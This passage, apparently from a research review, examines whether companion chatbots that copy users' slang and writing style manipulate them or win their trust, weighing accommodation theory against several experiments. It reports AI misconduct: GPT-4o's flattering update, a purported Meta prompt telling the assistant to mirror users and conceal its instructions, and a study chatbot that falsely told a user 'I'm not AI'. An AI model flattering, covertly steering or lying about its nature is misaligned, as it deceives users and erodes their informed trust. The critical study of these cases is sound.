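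*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users about manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This focus on purpose suits style matching better than a definition based on the copying alone, because users can't sensibly decide whether they mind a chatbot copying their slang until they know why it does so. But not all manipulation has a hidden purpose, since a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one.

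Covertness is still a useful warning sign. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire if people rely on it too much. When a company says nothing about style matching, that is a reason to ask what it is trying to achieve, though the answer may be harmless. A company that announced "we copy how you write because it sells upgrades" would be honest, but it could still be taking advantage of users who read the notice and couldn't say no.

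## The view that a chatbot is not a speaker and has no intent to perceive

A fourth view is that it is misleading to compare companion chatbots with people, as the earlier arguments did with the friend who picks up "ngl", the salesperson who puts on an accent and the politician who hides his Rolls-Royce. Accommodation theory explains convergence by what speakers want. On this view a chatbot doesn't want anything, so a user who wonders whether its slang is friendly or calculating is asking about a motive that doesn't exist.

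Giles, who began communication accommodation theory, disagrees. He and Gardikiotis describe a machine's adaptation to a person as essentially accommodative, and think the theory can help explain it. They accept that AI raises problems for the theory, such as whether technology is now a source of messages as well as a channel for them.

### How a chatbot's matching differs from a person's

In the Montreal experiment, listeners warmed to a French Canadian whose halting English showed he was making an effort. A chatbot can't show goodwill in this way, because a reply in the user's slang takes about as much computation as one of the same length in standard English. If matching comes from predicting text, a developer may have to do extra work to prevent it. A company may spend months building a component that matches users' style, but it doesn't do that work for any particular user.

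This contrast holds only for deliberate convergence, such as switching languages. People often match each other without trying, as did the students who shook their feet along with a stranger and never mentioned it. Users may also see effort where there is none. Giles and Gardikiotis cite a 2023 study in which Chad Edwards and colleagues found that people judged social robots more favourably when the robots adjusted too much than when they adjusted too little. Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that too much adjustment may look like an attempt to adapt, even if a clumsy one.

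A person who converges may also give something up. The Welsh learners' accent was part of who they were, and softening it for an English listener would have been a concession. A language model that has only been pretrained can continue a police report as readily as a teenager's texts, so it has no voice of its own to give up.

Most users use a model only after further training has given it a default style, which can be quite stable. The commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested answered informal requests in almost the same English as formal ones. A company can also write a voice into the system prompt. 404 Media reported that the prompt for one companion in Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave it an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and the beliefs of a conspiracy theorist. A chatbot can therefore have a usual voice, but it loses nothing by changing it.

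Users who see only their own chats may not know what a chatbot's usual voice is. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat over several weeks with Day, a companion chatbot they had built, then showed them excerpts from other people's chats. Participants noticed that Day matched the depth and tone of whoever it was talking to, and often began to wonder whether responses they had taken as personal followed a programmed pattern.

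Accommodation theory treats the wish for approval as a main reason for convergence, and that wish is hard to find in a chatbot. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings, approval may explain why the model writes as it does, but that doesn't mean the model is seeking approval in any particular conversation, any more than a dog bred for its friendly face is trying to look friendly.

A chatbot also doesn't belong to a social group, whereas the Welsh learners were defending a language they shared with other people. It isn't joining a community when it writes in a user's dialect, or snubbing that community when it keeps to standard English, though users may still feel included or snubbed. Giles and Gardikiotis think that a long relationship with an assistant could create an identity of "myself and my assistant", while other users might see humans as one group and machines as another. They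 cite work by Jackson and colleagues suggesting that the second view can reduce prejudice between groups of people.

A chatbot can also match millions of people at once, which makes its matching much less informative than a person's. Suppose a man picks up the slang of 60% of the people he likes and 20% of everyone else. If he starts using a new colleague's slang, the odds that he likes her triple (0.6 / 0.2 = 3). If a chatbot copies every user, both percentages are 100 and the ratio is 1, so she would learn nothing from its copying about how the chatbot or its company regarded her.

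The app can store what each of those users writes. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed 15 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. Several said that the companion's memory of earlier conversations made the relationship feel more real, and some shared more than they had intended. Chiu and Foote contrast the companion's memory with human memory, which is selective and lets people revise what they have shared. A companion that copies style from stored messages could likewise keep using slang that its user has since dropped.

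The biggest difference between a companion chatbot and a human speaker is that a company with commercial aims runs the chatbot. Two friends who use a messaging app can trust each other without trusting the app's owner, but Chiu and Foote point out that a companion chatbot and its platform are not clearly separable. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that contract workers for Meta reviewed people's conversations with its chatbots to help improve the chatbots, and saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. A salesperson also works for a company, but may like the customer. If the chatbot has no motives of its own, any motive behind its slang belongs to someone outside the conversation.

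### Where the intent could be

That person might work for the developer that trained the model or for the operator that runs the app, and these may be different companies. The user may also have asked for the matching, or the model may have learned it without anyone asking for it.

Day's matching seems to have been largely of the last kind. Yun and colleagues instructed Day to use casual, friend-like language, but they attribute its "sophisticated language mirroring" to the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rather than to their prompts. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), an analysis of thousands of interactions with language models, similarly suggests that polite phrases and empathetic replies are deliberate design, while vivid descriptions of experiences may have come by accident from training on human writing.

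Even Day's matching could have come from Claude's usual style, the researchers' request for friendly language or advice from a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before each session, Gemini read all of a participant's earlier chats and wrote a plan for the next one, including how to communicate with that person. The researchers had set up the whole system, but they hadn't decided to copy any particular participant's way of writing.

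Training targets are better evidence of what a developer wants. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) presents AnthroDial, a method for training models to chat in a more human-like way, so its developers clearly wanted that result. But training for a target can also produce something the developer didn't want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had been trying to make the model's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective".

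The programmer Willison (2025) first blamed GPT-4o's flattery on its system prompt, then added that OpenAI had confirmed that the prompt's instruction to match the user's "vibe" was not the cause. In a longer account, which Willison also quotes, OpenAI said that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI didn't set out to make a model that flattered users, but it released the model despite those testers' doubts. A company could strengthen style matching in the same way, by keeping whatever users respond well to.

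The clearest instruction to copy users is in a prompt that appears to come from Meta AI, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp. Someone posted a copy, dated August 2025, under the title *whatsapp*. The prompt instructs the model to mirror the user's style "in an EXTREME way" and to drop proper grammar if the user does. Meta may never have confirmed the text, but Anand's *Here are the common elements across system prompts from major LLM chatbots* quotes the same wording. Of the five chatbots Anand compared, only ChatGPT and Meta's had prompts with instructions to mirror the user's tone.

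If the copy of the prompt is genuine, somebody at Meta wanted the assistant to match its users. The stated reason is that the exchange should feel like a conversation between two people. Meta may have wanted that feeling because it thought people would find the assistant easier to use, or because it thought they would use it more, and the instruction would read the same either way.

Users who ask for a style know the motive behind it because it is their own. Someone who tells a companion to "text like my best friend" has little reason to complain when it uses slang. But users may not foresee all the effects of such a request. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* reports that role-playing prompts were particularly effective at moving models from defensive replies to more human-like language.

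### Treating a chatbot as if it had aims

Defenders of accommodation theory can accept all this and still say that it helps to treat a chatbot as if it had aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by assuming that it acts on beliefs and desires. The usual example is a chess program, whose opponent can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, whether or not it wants anything.

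The approach would have worked quite well with Day. For part of the study, Yun and colleagues instructed it to explore topics in depth, even if the participant tried to change the subject. For the rest, they told it to "get bored" and move on. Under the first instruction, a participant who assumed that Day wanted to hear more about a painful subject would have correctly expected more questions about it.

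*Toward an Agent Agnostic Transmission Model* proposes judging whether something is a communicator by what it does, and suggests three criteria that a person or a machine could meet: agency, interactivity and influence. A companion chatbot that responds to its user and affects what the user does next would meet the last two. If meeting those two is enough, a chatbot can be a speaker without having a mind.

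One objection is that a false explanation can predict behaviour as well as a true one. Someone who thought Day kept asking questions because it cared about them would also have expected more questions. But to judge whether the questions were manipulative, they would need to know whether Day cared or was following an instruction.

It is also unclear whether the user should infer the character's aims or the company's. The prompt for Grok's conspiracy theorist said that the character sincerely believed its theories. A user who inferred the companion's aims from its messages would learn about the character but not why xAI created it. A companion may also write "i just missed talking to u" because its character is affectionate, while the company wants the user to open the app more often.

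Treating the chatbot as having the motive could also shift blame away from the company. Yun and colleagues cite research in which people often blamed AIs less than humans for comparable wrongdoing. If users think their companion wants them to stay up late, they may overlook the people who tuned it to keep them up. The intentional stance is therefore a poor way to decide who is responsible for a companion's messages, though it is a reasonable way to predict them.

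### The motives users infer

Users attribute motives to chatbots even when they know chatbots have none. In Yun and colleagues' study, one participant thought Day was trying to impress them, another said it had "a mind of its own", and a third stopped trolling Day because it felt like being mean to someone. When Day kept returning to a subject, participants tended to see more intention behind what it wrote, and some felt pushed.

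Chiu and Foote found that people generally trusted their companion chatbots but were sceptical of the platforms behind them. One user said they worried more about the company than the technology. To protect themselves from the company, users gave fake names and separate email addresses, and many withheld photos, yet they told the chatbot about their health and relationships.

Not every participant was wary. One trusted the provider to use their data wisely, and another didn't think their data mattered much. A third was happy for the companion to share their conversations with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", as if the company were the chatbot's family. But most participants didn't think of the companion as conscious. Chiu and Foote recruited partly from a Reddit community for Replika users, so people who had left the app in disgust were probably less likely to take part.

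These interviews suggest that people who are suspicious of a company aren't necessarily suspicious of its chatbot. The interviews were about privacy, though, and a user who knows that a company stores messages may never have considered that the company could also use them to decide how the companion writes. Some participants did say that a friendly or casual tone made them share more than they usually would, and one mentioned oversharing by mistake.

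There is less evidence that users distrust messages because the system has adapted to them. Giles and Gardikiotis cite several studies in which people welcomed adaptation, including one by Majid and colleagues in which users thought better of chatbots with personalised communication styles. Users can like an adapted message and still distrust the firm that sent it, so researchers need to ask about both. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of how apps respond when users say goodbye, does this by measuring both whether people feel manipulated and whether they would hold the firm legally liable.

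### Two kinds of disclosure

A user can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing that it copies how they write. These are two separate facts that a company can disclose, but people often treat them as a single matter of transparency.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 492 students in total, that tested the first disclosure. Each student answered a series of questions, read a partner's answer to each one, and rated how close they felt to the partner on a nine-point scale. The partners' answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, an older Google model playing a student.

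When students believed their partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real people (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about itself, emotions and relationships, which may explain the difference. Closeness did not differ significantly when the questions were small talk.

Kleinert and colleagues then told other students that their partner was an AI, which was true for only about half of them. These students rated their closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 among students who believed their partner was human. They also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198. Their closeness ratings still rose over the conversation, by about 1.0 points compared with 1.2 among the others.

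The paper's full title says that the AI did better "only when labelled as human". The evidence for "only" is weak, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155). A safer conclusion is that people feel somewhat less close to any partner they believe is an AI. Kleinert and colleagues also describe work by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which people who had described an emotional situation preferred AI replies to human ones, but preferred the human replies once they knew the source.

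These experiments didn't test style matching, because Kleinert and colleagues had collected all the answers in advance and no partner could adapt to a student's writing. The experiments show that people can feel close to an AI that doesn't match their style, and that knowing it is an AI reduces the closeness a little. Someone who already knows their companion is an AI might react quite differently to learning that it has been copying their slang.

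*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* recommends that human-like systems identify themselves as AI and avoid implying that they are human. A company could do this on every screen without disclosing that its chatbot copies how users write. The WhatsApp prompt would make either disclosure less likely, since it tells the model not to call itself an AI unless the user asks, and never to reveal its instructions. Users could probably still guess from the name Meta AI that the assistant is an AI, but not that it copies their style.

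No study appears to have tested the second disclosure on its own. *The Adaptation Paradox*, for example, compared chatbots that did and didn't adapt their style, but participants didn't know about the adaptation. The end of Yun and colleagues' study comes closest. Participants had learned at the start that they would be talking to an AI, although the researchers had prompted the chatbot, Day, to pose as human. When one participant asked about its eating pizza, Day said, "I'm not AI". In the final interview, the researchers showed each participant Day's profile of them, its notes on how to talk to them, its memories and its goals.

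Some participants felt empowered by the reveal, while others felt what Yun and colleagues call "puppet-string" disenchantment. Twelve of the 22 wanted ways to limit Day's behaviour, such as telling it not to dig so deep when they were tired. But participants saw everything at once, so their disappointment may have come from the psychological profile or the hidden goals rather than the style. The study also had no comparison group that finished the month without the reveal.

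In the earlier experiment on mirroring between people, participants who believed that their partner was copying them on purpose thought less of that partner, so learning that a chatbot copies them might also affect how users see it. The effect might be weaker with a chatbot, because users may not expect sincerity from software, or stronger, because it would remind them of the company. To find out, researchers could tell all participants that their partner was an AI, but tell only half that it adapted to their style. Some participants in each half would need a chatbot that didn't adapt, to separate the effect of the copying from the effect of being told about it.

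### What the comparison with people can still explain

Accommodation theory explains both why speakers adjust their language and how listeners respond. The differences between chatbots and people undermine much of its account of speakers. But its account of listeners depends on what they believe, and users can believe that a chatbot is making an effort or wants to be their friend. The theory may therefore still predict users' reactions even if the chatbot has no such motive.

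Some evidence suggests that people respond to chatbots much as they respond to other people. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converge on each other. One of Yun and colleagues' participants thought she had started using exclamation marks because the chatbot, Day, did. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, students grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI, though less close than to one they believed was human.

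The reactions may not fully carry over, and they could change as people learn more about the technology. Giles and Gardikiotis expect users' judgments to depend partly on whether users see machines as cold and competent or as warm, and note that these stereotypes shift as AI changes. Much of the research also uses robots and voice assistants, or asks people to imagine an encounter. *Can you repeat that again?* (Craig, Lin and colleagues, 2024), for example, used imagined encounters to study reactions to voice assistants that adjusted too much or too little.

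Of these concepts, overaccommodation applies most easily to chatbots because it has always depended on the listener's judgment. A user can find a companion's slang excessive or patronising even if no one at the company chose how much slang it should use. Explanations that rely on the effort a speaker puts into convergence apply less well. Users who admire a chatbot for making an effort to talk like them are responding much as the listeners in Montreal did, even though the chatbot has made no effort.

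## Does style matching make users like or trust a chatbot more?

Experiments so far give little sign that users like or trust a chatbot more when it copies their style, though this would be expected if people respond to chatbots much as they respond to each other. In the experiment closest to a companion app, users were slightly less satisfied with a chatbot that adapted its style than with one whose style was fixed. People do seem to like a chatbot more when it shares their opinions, and perhaps when it shares their personality, but a chatbot can do both without adopting any of their writing style.

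### An adaptive companion that pleased people less

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, 162 US adults chatted for ten minutes about everyday topics with a companion called Kagami, which ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. About a third saw no picture of the chatbot, about a third chose one of seven animal pictures, and the rest described a character, such as an old owl in reading glasses, for an image model to draw. Within each group, half the participants got a chatbot with a static style and half got one that adapted its style to theirs, without knowing which they had.

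The static chatbot's only style instruction was to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". The adaptive version used the component described earlier, which turned a profile of the user's last five messages into an instruction about tone. It put a new instruction at the front of the prompt before every reply.

Brandt and Wang had predicted that people would prefer the adaptive version. Instead, participants thought the static chatbot adapted more to the way they were talking, rating it 4.14 out of 5 against 3.74 for the adaptive one, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. They also found the static chatbot more satisfying, more personal and more like a living being. On the other four main ratings, the two versions did not differ significantly:

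| Rating | p-value, static against adaptive | Variation explained by style |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.009 | 3.5% |
| Seeming like a living being | 0.022 | 2.7% |
| Personalization | 0.046 | 1.9% |
| Trust | 0.056 | 1.6% |
| Engagement | 0.072 | 1.3% |
| Rapport | 0.093 | 1.1% |
| Social presence | 0.151 | 0.6% |

These effects are small, and with seven ratings there is a fair chance that one or two will be significant by luck. Brandt and Wang used a standard correction for this problem in a separate analysis of what people talked about. Applied to the ratings in the table, the same correction would raise the lowest p-value from 0.009 to 0.063, leaving none of the seven differences significant. The firmest result in the experiment is the difference in how adaptive the chatbots seemed (p = 0.003), which is not one of the seven.

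The pictures mattered too, though less than the paper's abstract suggests. People who designed their own character felt more rapport with the chatbot than people who picked a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53), but neither group differed significantly from those who saw no picture. Brandt and Wang contrast users' visible control over the picture with the hidden matching of their style. But nobody had visible control over the style, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked the matching more if they had chosen it.

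### What the experiment does not separate

Brandt and Wang think covert matching backfired because it made the chatbot seem incoherent. A chatbot that matches a user whose style varies has to vary its own style too, and users may have felt that it kept stepping out of character. This is plausible, but Brandt and Wang proposed it after seeing the results, and they describe the analysis behind it as exploratory. They also asked participants in their survey whether the chatbot had used a consistent style throughout. The answers would have tested this explanation directly, but Brandt and Wang do not report them.

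The paper also suggests that the adaptive chatbot adjusted too much to its users. This doesn't fit the paper's data well, because users thought the adaptive chatbot adjusted less than the static one.

A more basic problem is that the two chatbots matched their users about equally well, with no significant difference in their average language style matching scores. Only the trends differed significantly, because the static chatbot's score fell over the conversation while the adaptive one's held steadier. That difference was 0.006 a turn, or 0.06 over ten turns, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the averages really were equal, the static chatbot must have matched its users slightly better at the start, when they were forming an impression of it.

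The static chatbot therefore matched its users' style too. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found that ordinary ChatGPT models converge on their users' function words, and Kagami ran on a model from the same company. People who thought the static version was adapting to them may have been right. In effect, the experiment compared a model's usual matching with the same matching plus instructions that kept changing.

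Those instructions also changed the tone. They summarised a profile of pronoun and article use in a word like "casual", and the model then wrote in whatever way it associated with that word. The speakers of unequal status in Thakerar's recordings similarly adjusted to a stereotype of how the other person talked. Some participants therefore got a chattier companion than the moderately formal one, and they may have disliked the chattiness. A fixed style can also affect people's impressions without any matching. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of short, task-focused chats, suggests that a chatbot's style can change how well people think it communicates even when they show little sign of adopting it.

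The experiment also can't show whether secrecy did any damage, because nobody in it learned about the matching.

A better control for the matching itself would follow Bailenson and Yee, who showed their comparison group a stranger's head movements. Each participant in the control group would get a chatbot whose instructions came from another participant's messages. Its style would shift about as often and as far as the matching chatbot's, but not towards its own user. If people rated both chatbots below one with a fixed style, the shifting would be the likely cause. If they rated the matching chatbot below the control, the lower rating would likely be due to the matching.

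Until someone runs that experiment, the finding is only that one adaptive system, using a small model in a ten-minute chat, did somewhat worse than one fixed style.

### A chatbot with the user's personality

Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Participants, who all knew they were talking to an AI, chatted with two versions of an OpenAI model and then rated both on six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that we are similar". The researchers used the average of the six ratings, from −2 to 2, to measure how close people felt to the chatbot.

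In the first experiment, the prompt gave one version of the chatbot an anxious person's answers to a standard anxiety questionnaire and the other a calm person's answers. Overall, participants felt closer to the calm version (0.61 against −0.20), but the more anxious they were, the more their ratings shifted towards the anxious version. Among the 89 people in the analysis, this effect had a size (d) of 0.57, and 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. Anxious people also wrote more negative messages to the anxious version, which is relevant to whether such a companion could make someone's anxiety worse.

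The second experiment did the same with extroversion, and the effect was a little smaller (d = 0.44, 97 people). Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted version than introverts did, but the introverted version had no similar appeal to introverts.

In the third experiment, which Castiello and colleagues had registered in advance, participants first filled in a personality questionnaire. One version of the chatbot then took on the participant's profile and the other its exact opposite. People felt closer to the version with their own profile (d = 0.57, 100 people), and 64% of them preferred it. This effect size is a difference between two average ratings, whereas the earlier two were converted from correlations, so the matching figures of 0.57 don't measure quite the same thing.

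None of this was style matching, because the chatbot's personality was set before the first message. In the first two experiments, Castiello and colleagues even limited the chatbot's memory to the prompt and the most recent eight turns, to prevent the drift towards the participant's language that Brandt and Wang were trying to produce.

The versions also differed in what they talked about. Words such as "worry" and "nervous" set the anxious version apart. "Adventure" and "climbing" were more typical of the extroverted version, and "reading" and "quiet" of the introverted one. An extrovert who enjoyed hearing about a climbing trip may have liked the topic rather than the chatbot's style.

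Three of the six questionnaire statements were about feeling similar, different or distant, and none were about trust. In the second experiment, the link with extroversion appeared in the answers about similarity and difference. Extroverts had correctly noticed that an extroverted chatbot resembled them, but that doesn't mean they liked it. The third experiment gives stronger evidence of liking, because people were also more willing to chat again with the version that had their own profile.

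The third experiment has a different weakness, because the opposite of most people's personality is unpleasant. Someone who scores 1.5 for agreeableness on a scale from −2 to 2 would meet a chatbot with a score of −1.5. The chatbots with the participants' own profiles sent more positive messages than their opposites, by a full standard deviation, and fewer negative ones. The participants who most preferred their own profile were the agreeable and extroverted ones, whose opposites would have been surly or withdrawn. Much of the preference could therefore be for a pleasant partner over an unpleasant one. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), which compared eight fixed chatbot personalities, found that people trusted pessimistic chatbots slightly less than optimistic ones. A fairer comparison would have given each participant some other person's profile instead of the reverse of their own.

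*Vibe Check* (2025) has a similar problem. People tended to rate the chatbot that helped them as more likeable and trustworthy when its personality was closer to their own. But the study's three chatbots expressed their personalities to a low, medium or high degree, and the medium one was by far the closest match for most users. They may have liked it because it was moderate rather than because it matched them. The study was too small to detect reliably whether a closer match had any effect beyond the differences between the three chatbots.

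### A chatbot with the user's opinions

A much larger experiment found almost no benefit from a matching personality. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Bytes of a Feather*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with a chatbot for three to five minutes. For each person, the chatbot, a version of GPT-5, was randomly set to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the topic.

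This experiment is useful because it varied personality and opinion separately, and the two are easily confused in ordinary use. Opinion clearly mattered more. When the chatbot's position was one standard deviation closer to a participant's own, trust was 0.22 standard deviations higher, perceived competence 0.19 and satisfaction 0.16. The corresponding figures for personality were −0.07, −0.06 and −0.05, so a closer personality match went with slightly worse ratings, if anything.

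The negative figures came from introverts. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did and found it less warm. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may struggle to keep a conversation going, while an extrovert can easily fill the gaps. They also suggest that people may have grown used to outgoing chatbots and now expect them.

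Introverts also rated the introverted chatbot as less similar to themselves than extroverts did. A prompt can therefore give a chatbot a personality that scores as intended on a questionnaire, as this one did, without making users with that personality feel that the chatbot is like them. This weakens the experiment as evidence against the idea that people like a chatbot they find similar, but gives more reason to think that a company can't count on making users feel that similarity.

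If a companion chatbot copied a user's slang and agreed with their opinions, the agreement would probably increase the user's trust more than the slang would, even if the user thought the slang was the reason.

People who trusted the chatbot more were not necessarily more open to influence. Participants changed their minds more after talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, although they rated it as less persuasive. This is partly to be expected, since people who already agree with a chatbot have less reason to change their minds. Even so, ratings of trust and persuasiveness are a poor guide to how much a chatbot has influenced someone.

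### A chatbot with the dialect of the user's group

The features matched so far belong to an individual. A dialect or slang also belongs to a group, whose members can dislike a chatbot copying it. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use queer slang, all in the United States, in *Not Like Us, Hunty*.

Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details in them, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A chatbot suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or rely on their own memory. The study measured trust by the proportion of suggestions they accepted and by their ratings of how much they trusted the chatbot.

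Basoah and colleagues found that speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot that used standard English more than one that used their dialect (d = 0.19). They were also more satisfied with the standard English chatbot (0.20), found it less frustrating (0.21) and accepted slightly more of its suggestions (0.12). Their preference for it was stronger when they had to choose between the two (0.44). The researchers had expected the African American English chatbot to do better on every measure.

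The queer slang speakers were more divided. They found the slang chatbot more frustrating (0.25) but also felt more strongly that someone was there (0.23). They trusted the two chatbots equally and preferred neither overall. One participant enjoyed being called "diva", while another thought the chatbot was mocking LGBT people. A companion that uses a lot of slang could therefore feel more present to its users without earning more of their trust.

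Their comments suggest what went wrong. Several people thought the chatbot overdid it, and one pointed out that even people who use queer slang don't talk like that constantly. Others thought the style didn't suit the occasion, or that standard English sounded more reliable. Some objected to who was behind the words, including one speaker of African American English who disliked the idea of an AI using the dialect, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. That objection is about perceived intent and who has the right to a way of speaking, so a more accurate imitation would not necessarily change it.

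However, the experiment was very different from a companion app. The suggestions came from a bank of phrases that GPT-4 had written in advance, and every participant in a group was given the same kind of language, however strongly they used the dialect themselves. The chatbot also used the dialect before participants had written anything. It was therefore matching an idea of how their group writes, and people who share a dialect have good reason to resent that. The statistical results also exclude participants who did not recognise the language as an attempt at their dialect.

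Users might respond better to a companion that picked up a few features of their dialect after they had written in it for a week, but no experiment described here has tested that. Current commercial chatbots adopt almost no African American English when users write in it, and this evidence suggests that many of those users may be content with that, at least when they want a factual answer.

### Trials that matched each person's writing

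Few experiments have measured how an individual writes and then built a chatbot to write the same way. Pepping, De Wit and colleagues (2025) did so with 88 university students in *User-Chatbot Similarity in Communication Style and Avatar Appearance for Enhanced Learning*. They made a linguistic profile of each student's writing, then had ChatGPT write in a style that was either similar to the profile or not. Some students also got an avatar they had designed to look like themselves. Neither kind of similarity significantly affected how much students learned or how much they trusted the chatbot. Interviews afterwards suggested that obstacles kept students from seeing themselves in the chatbot.

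A trial with 88 people is likely to detect a difference only if it is large, around 0.6 standard deviations. The result therefore rules out a large benefit from style matching but not a modest one.

For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, McMahon (2026) had participants, mostly students, hold six short debates with GPT-4o-mini on questions such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age everywhere. McMahon instructed the model to aim for a language style matching score of 0.80 in three debates and 0.25 in the other three. The chatbot always took the side opposite the participant's, which kept disagreement constant.

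Participants trusted the matching chatbot more but changed their minds more after debating the mismatched one, though neither difference was statistically significant. The mismatched chatbot persuaded some people strongly and put others off altogether. McMahon had it write as an analyst or a policy adviser to keep its style consistent, so it may have sounded more expert as well as less like the user.

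When McMahon gave the chatbots a plain instruction to mirror the user's style, they either matched it too subtly for anyone to notice or repeated exactly what the user had just written. A developer who adds a similar instruction to a system prompt may get either result without knowing which.

Two earlier trials that McMahon describes are no more conclusive. Spillner and Wenig found in 2021 that people who used a chatbot that aligned with their language felt less frustrated and thought the task took less effort. Zhao and colleagues, in 2024, tested a negotiating chatbot that reused its users' words and found no significant effect on satisfaction or trustworthiness. The theory would predict the lower effort in the first trial from its second motive for convergence, being understood, and users could feel that benefit without liking the chatbot.

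Some people enjoy having their style matched. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, ten participants liked it when the AI adopted a conversational style, words or names that suited them, such as "mate". One typed "lol" and got "LOL" back. Another asked the AI to talk more conversationally, and it did. In interviews, participants said an AI's ability to follow such requests helped them trust it. These people noticed the change in style, and some had asked for it, so their trust may have come from being listened to. They had also chosen to confide in an AI, unlike most people who sign up for an experiment.

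*The Mirror Effect* (Acevedo Diaz, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI creates a feeling of connection by reflecting the grammar of what users write. Across 76,497 pairs of consecutive messages, the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was on average 67% similar. But the messages come from conversations between people, and nobody rated how connected they felt. The paper also doesn't report how similar two unrelated messages would be. That figure could be nearly as high, since most English sentences use much the same mix of word types.

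### Why the results differ

The experiments look less contradictory once they are set out by what the chatbot matched and whether its style followed the user during the chat:

| Experiment | What the chatbot matched | Followed the user's style? | Effect on liking or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Adaptation Paradox* | Tone, based on function words | Yes, at every turn | Less satisfaction; no significant difference in trust |
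| McMahon | Function words and vocabulary | Yes | No significant difference in trust |
| Pepping and colleagues | A profile of the user's writing | It followed the profile | No significant difference in trust |
| Castiello and colleagues | Anxiety or personality | No | People felt closer; trust not measured |
| Eder and colleagues | Extroversion | No | Little effect, or slightly negative |
| Eder and colleagues | Opinion | No | More trust, warmth and satisfaction |
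| Basoah and colleagues | A group's dialect or slang | No | Less trust among speakers of African American English; no difference among queer slang speakers |

Matching users' opinions produced the clearest benefit, while matching their function words produced no reliable benefit. This may be because people have to notice a similarity before they like it, and they rarely notice function words. On the speed dates that Ireland and colleagues studied, matching in function words was almost unrelated to how similar the two people felt. If chatbots are no different, a company that wants users to feel that a chatbot is like them has to copy something visible, such as slang or spelling. But users who see the copying can also wonder about the reason for it. Covert matching would avoid this suspicion but lose most of the effect.

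Matching could still work even if users don't feel similar to the chatbot, for example by making replies easier to read. Spillner and Wenig's result is tentative evidence for this, but only for effort and frustration.

Steadiness is a weaker explanation than Brandt and Wang suggest. The chatbots people felt closer to had a fixed character, and Brandt and Wang's shifting one did worse, but McMahon's matching chatbot also adapted during the debate, and people did not trust it less. No trial has compared a companion that changes its style sharply from one message to the next with one that changes slowly over weeks, as a companion drifting into lower case and "ngl" probably would.

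When a chatbot copies a user's style, whether that style marks a social group probably matters more than how accurately or consistently the chatbot copies it. Many unrelated people drop capitals or write "yesssss", but using a dialect implies belonging to a group, and a chatbot doesn't belong to one. Similarly, listeners in Giles and Smith's 1979 study liked a speaker to match their speed but not their pronunciation. The two kinds of style overlap, though, because much internet slang began in African American English or queer communities. A companion chatbot could therefore copy a group's style while copying what looks like a user's ordinary casual writing.

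Making a chatbot friendlier in other ways does not reliably make users like or trust it more either. In *CompanionSim* (2026), 628 Americans found chatbots slightly less likable, and trusted them less, when prompts made the chatbots behave like companions. Claims about a relationship with the user had a consistently negative effect. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that 76% of participants in its first study wanted future AI to be more humanlike than the one they had just used. But making a chatbot more humanlike did not raise trust for every group of users, including when researchers measured trust by how many points people gave the AI in a game with real incentives.

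A small effect is still possible. An experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, and the largest trial that matched individual users' writing had 162. A company with millions of users could easily run an experiment that large, and could profit from an effect that no academic study so far would have detected.

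## Does style matching harm users?

No study has measured how much harm style matching does. Researchers have studied heavy users of companion chatbots, and companions that plead with users to stay, but they did not vary how closely the chatbot copied its user's writing. The case against style matching therefore depends on chains of cause and effect, and evidence supports only some of the steps.

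### Five alleged harms

The alleged harms are misplaced trust, disclosure of private matters, dependence, reinforced distress or false belief, and easier selling. Each needs more than a companion that writes like its user:

| Alleged harm | What has to follow from the matching | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | The user trusts the companion more, then relies on a wrong answer | Trials of matching found no reliable gain in trust |
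| Disclosure | The user feels at ease and reveals more than they meant to, and someone misuses it | Some users say a casual tone made them share more |
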